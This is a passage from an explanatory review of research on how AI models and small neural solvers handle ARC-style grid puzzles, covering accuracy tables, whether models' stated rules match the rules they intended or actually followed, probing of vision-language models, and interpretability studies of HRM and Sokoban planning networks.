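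The table gives results for one attempt per input, in percent. The models could run Python code and used a medium reasoning budget.

| Solver | Input | Right grid | Intended rule, all inputs | Intended rule, right grids only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 80.3 |
| o3 | Pictures | 29.2 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
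| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pictures | 5.8 | 23.5 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Pictures | 6.9 | 14.4 | 57.6 |
| People | Pictures | 73 | unknown | 74.0 |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 produced more correct grids than people did, but about 27 percent of those correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. Accuracy therefore overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended concept. This isn't true of Claude, which stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the correct grid.

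With pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so accuracy understates how often they found the rule. They often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or wrote the wrong number for a colour, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Such visual errors affected 49 percent of o3's answers and 77 percent of Gemini's. Pictures also made the rule harder to find, since every model stated it less often than with text.

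The comparison with people is less certain. About 7 percent of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but the researchers couldn't classify another 19 percent, mostly because the descriptions were unclear or missing. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, people would have done no better than o3. People also saw colours instead of numbers, so they couldn't have used a rule like Claude's.

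### Unintended rules and the numbers for colours

In another task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest, using the colour numbers to break ties. This rule fit the demonstrations but gave the wrong output for the test.

More test inputs don't always expose an unintended rule. In one task with overlapping shapes, the solver must identify the shape at the bottom of the stack. Claude chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. The shapes on top hide some of the bottom shape's cells, so its density is usually low. This rule works for all the demonstrations and test inputs. It would fail if a thin cross lay on top of a large solid square, because the cross would have the lower density.

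Beger and colleagues also tested whether models depend on the digits used to write the grids. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and gave the public ARC evaluation tasks to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its accuracy fell from 79.0 to 65.2 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23.0 to 15.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The underlying puzzles were the same, so a solver with the right procedure should have coped with the new symbols. The model may have been using the order of the numbers, or it may have had more practice at reading grids of digits.

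### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

A model could find an answer in one way and describe a different one. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared each output grid with the stated rule, and the two matched in 92 to 98 percent of cases. But a match is weak evidence when two rules give the same output. For example, the answer 6 for the row 9 6 2 matches both the middle-colour rule and Claude's rule.

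We calculate from the published percentages that, with text input, o3 produced the right grid 96 percent of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55 percent of the time when it stated an unintended one. The figures for Gemini are 95 and 54 percent. If the unintended rules had been loose descriptions of a sound method, the grids should have been right about as often as with intended rules. Part of the gap may arise because models use unintended rules more often on harder tasks.

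A model can also state different rules when given the same input more than once. Beger and colleagues ran 48 test inputs three times each, and each model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54 to 56 percent of the inputs.

*PotARCin* describes a stricter check on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each of five models wrote the rule of an ARC task as a Python program. In separate conversations, it did other exercises with the same rule, such as judging whether new pairs of grids follow it or working backwards from an output to a possible input. Some models wrote a program that passed the task's official examples but then made a mistake in another exercise. In these cases, the program agreed with the mistaken answer only 21.1 percent of the time, so the model usually contradicted its own program. (When the other answer was right, they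 agreed 99.1 percent of the time, but two right answers can hardly disagree.)

The models couldn't see their programs during the other exercises, so they may have inferred a different rule the second time. Either way, a model that can state the right rule doesn't reliably follow it. GPT-5.4 had passed every exercise on 20 tasks, but when it got ten new versions of the exercises for each task, it failed at least once on 15 of the tasks. None of its 20 written programs failed, even on up to 10,000 additional examples.

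### Ten test inputs for every task

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new tasks for the 16 ConceptARC concepts by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, the layout might be a yellow rectangle surrounded by red cells, with more objects inside the rectangle. If the program selects the objects inside and recolours them green, the task belongs to "inside and outside". They used the program to make ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 tasks, each with three demonstrations and ten test inputs. They reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2 percent that had an inconsistent rule or ambiguous demonstrations.

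They tested eight open language models, which read the grids as text. They also trained two small solvers, VARC and TRM, from scratch on the demonstrations. The table compares the share of tasks where all ten grids were right to the share we would expect if every grid had the same chance of being right, independently of the others. All figures are percentages.

| Solver | Right grids | All ten right, if independent | All ten right, actual |
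|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.48 | 1.1 | 23.17 |
| VARC, 3 examples per task | 17.59 | close to 0 | 2 |
| VARC, 24 examples per task | 77.4 | 7.7 | 58.3 |

None of the language models got all ten grids right on as many as 24 percent of tasks. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48 percent of grids right. If its successes were independent, it would get all ten right on about 1 percent of tasks (0.6348¹⁰), but it did so more than twenty times as often. It also got all ten wrong on 6.8 percent of tasks, which would almost never happen under independence.

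Qwen's successes therefore cluster by task, as we would expect if it finds a working rule for some tasks but not for others. However, on 70 percent of tasks it got some but not all of the ten grids right, with an average of 5.8. If it applied the right rule perfectly whenever it found it and failed completely otherwise, it would get all ten right on about 63 percent of tasks and none right on the rest.

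These partial successes could come from an unintended rule that works for some inputs. Qwen answered each test input separately, so it may also have inferred different rules for the same task. Or it may have inferred the intended rule but made mistakes writing out the grids. A model that writes each grid correctly 95 percent of the time gets all ten right only 60 percent of the time. The clustering could also come partly from differences in difficulty, because a solver without a complete procedure would still do better on easy tasks.

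Ambiguous demonstrations probably explain few of the failures. On 69 percent of tasks, at least one model solved each of the ten inputs. Qwen's accuracy also varied by concept, from 83 percent on finding the centre to 36 percent on "same and different" and 33 percent on counting.

VARC improved greatly when Mondorf and colleagues trained it on 24 examples per task instead of three. It then got all ten grids right on 58.3 percent of tasks, about three quarters of the maximum possible for a solver with its overall accuracy. Qwen reached just over a third of its own maximum. VARC's results are therefore much closer to those expected of a solver that either has a task's procedure or doesn't. The comparison is uneven because VARC had eight times as many examples as the language models, but its results show that a small network can learn rules that work on many new grids if it has enough examples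 of them.

### Tasks that cluster inside the network

Mondorf and colleagues also examined how Qwen represents the tasks internally. They recorded the network's activity at each layer just after the third demonstration, when it had received all the information needed to infer the rule. For each task, they averaged this activity over eight sets of demonstrations.

They then measured how often two tasks with the same action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, had more similar activity than two tasks with different actions. A score of 50 percent means that the activity shows no grouping by action. They did the same for the concept, the layout and the way of selecting objects. In the early layers, Qwen grouped tasks mainly by layout. In layer 39, where grouping by action was strongest, the scores were:

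| What the tasks have in common | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Action | 73.4 |
| Concept | 64.5 |
| Layout | 62.5 |
| Way of selecting objects | 57.7 |

Tasks with the same action often look alike, so Qwen could have produced this result without knowing the rule. When the researchers compared only tasks that looked similar, the score for action fell only to 71.6 percent. Measurements of the grids' visible features, such as size and colours, gave a score of 60 percent, so Qwen's grouping reflects more than those features.

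These clusters don't show that Qwen carries out the right procedure. A rule also has to specify *which* objects to change, and the score for selection was the lowest of the four. In the task of removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule of removing the two smallest has the right action but the wrong selection. A network that made this mistake could still place the task in the "remove" cluster. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar pattern but got only 33 percent of the grids right, so a network can group tasks by action without being able to solve most of them.

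Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, so the network may not use these clusters when it answers. They suggest shifting a task's internal representation towards a different cluster and checking whether the output changes to match. If the network then recoloured the objects in a task about moving them, the representation would have affected its answer.

### Information inside models that answer wrongly

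A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a network's internal activity. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, used probes to study how vision-language models process diagrams. Each diagram has five lettered shapes, with arrows between some of them. The table shows the percentage of questions about the diagrams that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly.

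| Question | Guessing | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is shape A? | 12.5 | 95.5 |
| Is there an arrow between A and B? | 50.0 | 81.2 |
| Which way does the arrow between A and B point? | 50.0 | 53.9 |
| Is there a path from A to B? | 50.0 | 55.9 |

In the positive examples for the last question, two arrows form a path through one other shape, so the question is a very small version of Jake's puzzle. The model did little better than guessing on this question and on the one about the direction of an arrow.

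Even so, the probes could predict both properties from the model's internal activity better than chance. Yoshida and colleagues therefore suggest that the information is present but the model fails to use it. The evidence is stronger for the direction of an arrow, where the probes' accuracy rose sharply once the model had processed the part of the question that identified the two shapes. For paths, accuracy was only slightly above chance.

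The standard for success was also lenient. For each layer, the researchers reported the probe's accuracy at the best position in the picture and counted any result above chance as a success. With 200 test diagrams for each set of yes-or-no questions, the best of a few hundred probes guessing at random would be right about 60 percent of the time.

In early trials, the probes themselves took shortcuts. A probe for the colour of shape A reached 100 percent accuracy in parts of the picture by reporting whatever colour was there, regardless of whether the shape was A. Yoshida and colleagues solved this by adding training diagrams with no shape A, for which the right answer was "none". A probe that reports any colour it finds gets these diagrams wrong, so it has to learn to identify the shape first. Without this correction, the researchers could have concluded that the vision-language model had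 linked a colour to shape A when it hadn't.

To test whether the model used the information the probes had found, they replaced its internal activity with an average at the positions where the probes did well, then did the same at an equal number of random positions. In the last layer of the part that processes pictures, the first replacement lowered accuracy on the shape of A by 55.7 points more than the random one. The model therefore uses some of the activity that the probes identified. The test is inconclusive for paths and arrow directions because the model's accuracy on them was already close to chance and could hardly fall further.

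### Changing what a solver has stored

Small solvers are better suited to such experiments because researchers know the puzzle's rules and can predict what a change should do. Deleting the information a probe detects may do no more harm than deleting something at random, as Rodrigues and Kang found with HRM. They had more success changing the whole internal state of one of HRM's two modules.

On Sudoku, the slow module holds the developing solution. Setting its state to zero lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 points when done in the first round and by 26.0 points when done in the last. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced this state with the state from a different Sudoku, HRM's answer shifted towards the other puzzle, and even some of the digits printed in the original grid changed. Stopping all updates to the fast module's state had almost no effect.

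On mazes, the fast module holds the route while HRM is working on it. Replacing the fast module's state with one from a different maze from the fifth round onwards reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. The slow module mattered most in the last round, when HRM produces its answer. HRM had largely settled on a route after the first round. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that HRM's internal state changes most sharply at the first step on mazes, but over several steps on Sudoku. These experiments show where HRM stores its working answer, but not how HRM improves that answer.

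Ren and Liu partly explain how HRM solves Sudoku. The wrong grids on which it gets stuck can be understood as grids where small changes only create more conflicts between digits. A solver that keeps making small changes to reduce conflicts would get stuck in the same way, so HRM may be following a procedure of this kind, which doesn't always find the answer. Ren and Liu also traced how HRM's internal state changed as it solved easy puzzles. Before HRM was trained with easier copies of puzzles, the traces depended on the particular digits. Afterward, puzzles with the same cells missing produced nearly identical traces, even though their digits were different. This suggests that the training made HRM's method more general, but the traces show only two dimensions of a much larger internal state.

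In some networks, researchers have changed one piece of stored information and correctly predicted the result. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a network that learned from taxi routes. The researchers chose two intersections that are each one move from the same destination but require different moves to reach it. They changed the network's internal record of the taxi's position from one intersection to the other. In 93.0 percent of 200 cases, the network chose the right move for the new position. It did so in 8.0 percent of cases when the researchers inserted a random intersection instead, and in none when they changed nothing. The network evidently uses its record of the taxi's position. Because the destination was only one move away, the test doesn't show how the network plans a longer route.

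According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), earlier studies found that transformers trained on mazes store which cells are connected and use this internal map to solve the maze.

The most detailed account of a procedure comes from the box-pushing game Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that stores a plan for its future moves. Editing this plan in levels with an obvious short route made the agent form a worse plan and carry it out. This is good evidence that the stored plan guides the agent's actions.

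Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how another Sokoban network builds its plans. It has a recurrent memory with several layers of numbers, each laid out like the board. In some of these layers, a high number on a square means that if a box gets there, the player will push it in a particular direction, such as right. The network builds a route roughly like this:

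1. It starts plans at the boxes and at the targets.
2. It extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The connections between layers encode how each push changes a box's position.
3. If a route turns out badly, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can take over.

The network learned these steps from playing the game. They can apply to any arrangement of boxes and walls because the same connections operate on every square. Taufeeque and colleagues have explained only part of the network, so it may also use shortcuts that they haven't found.
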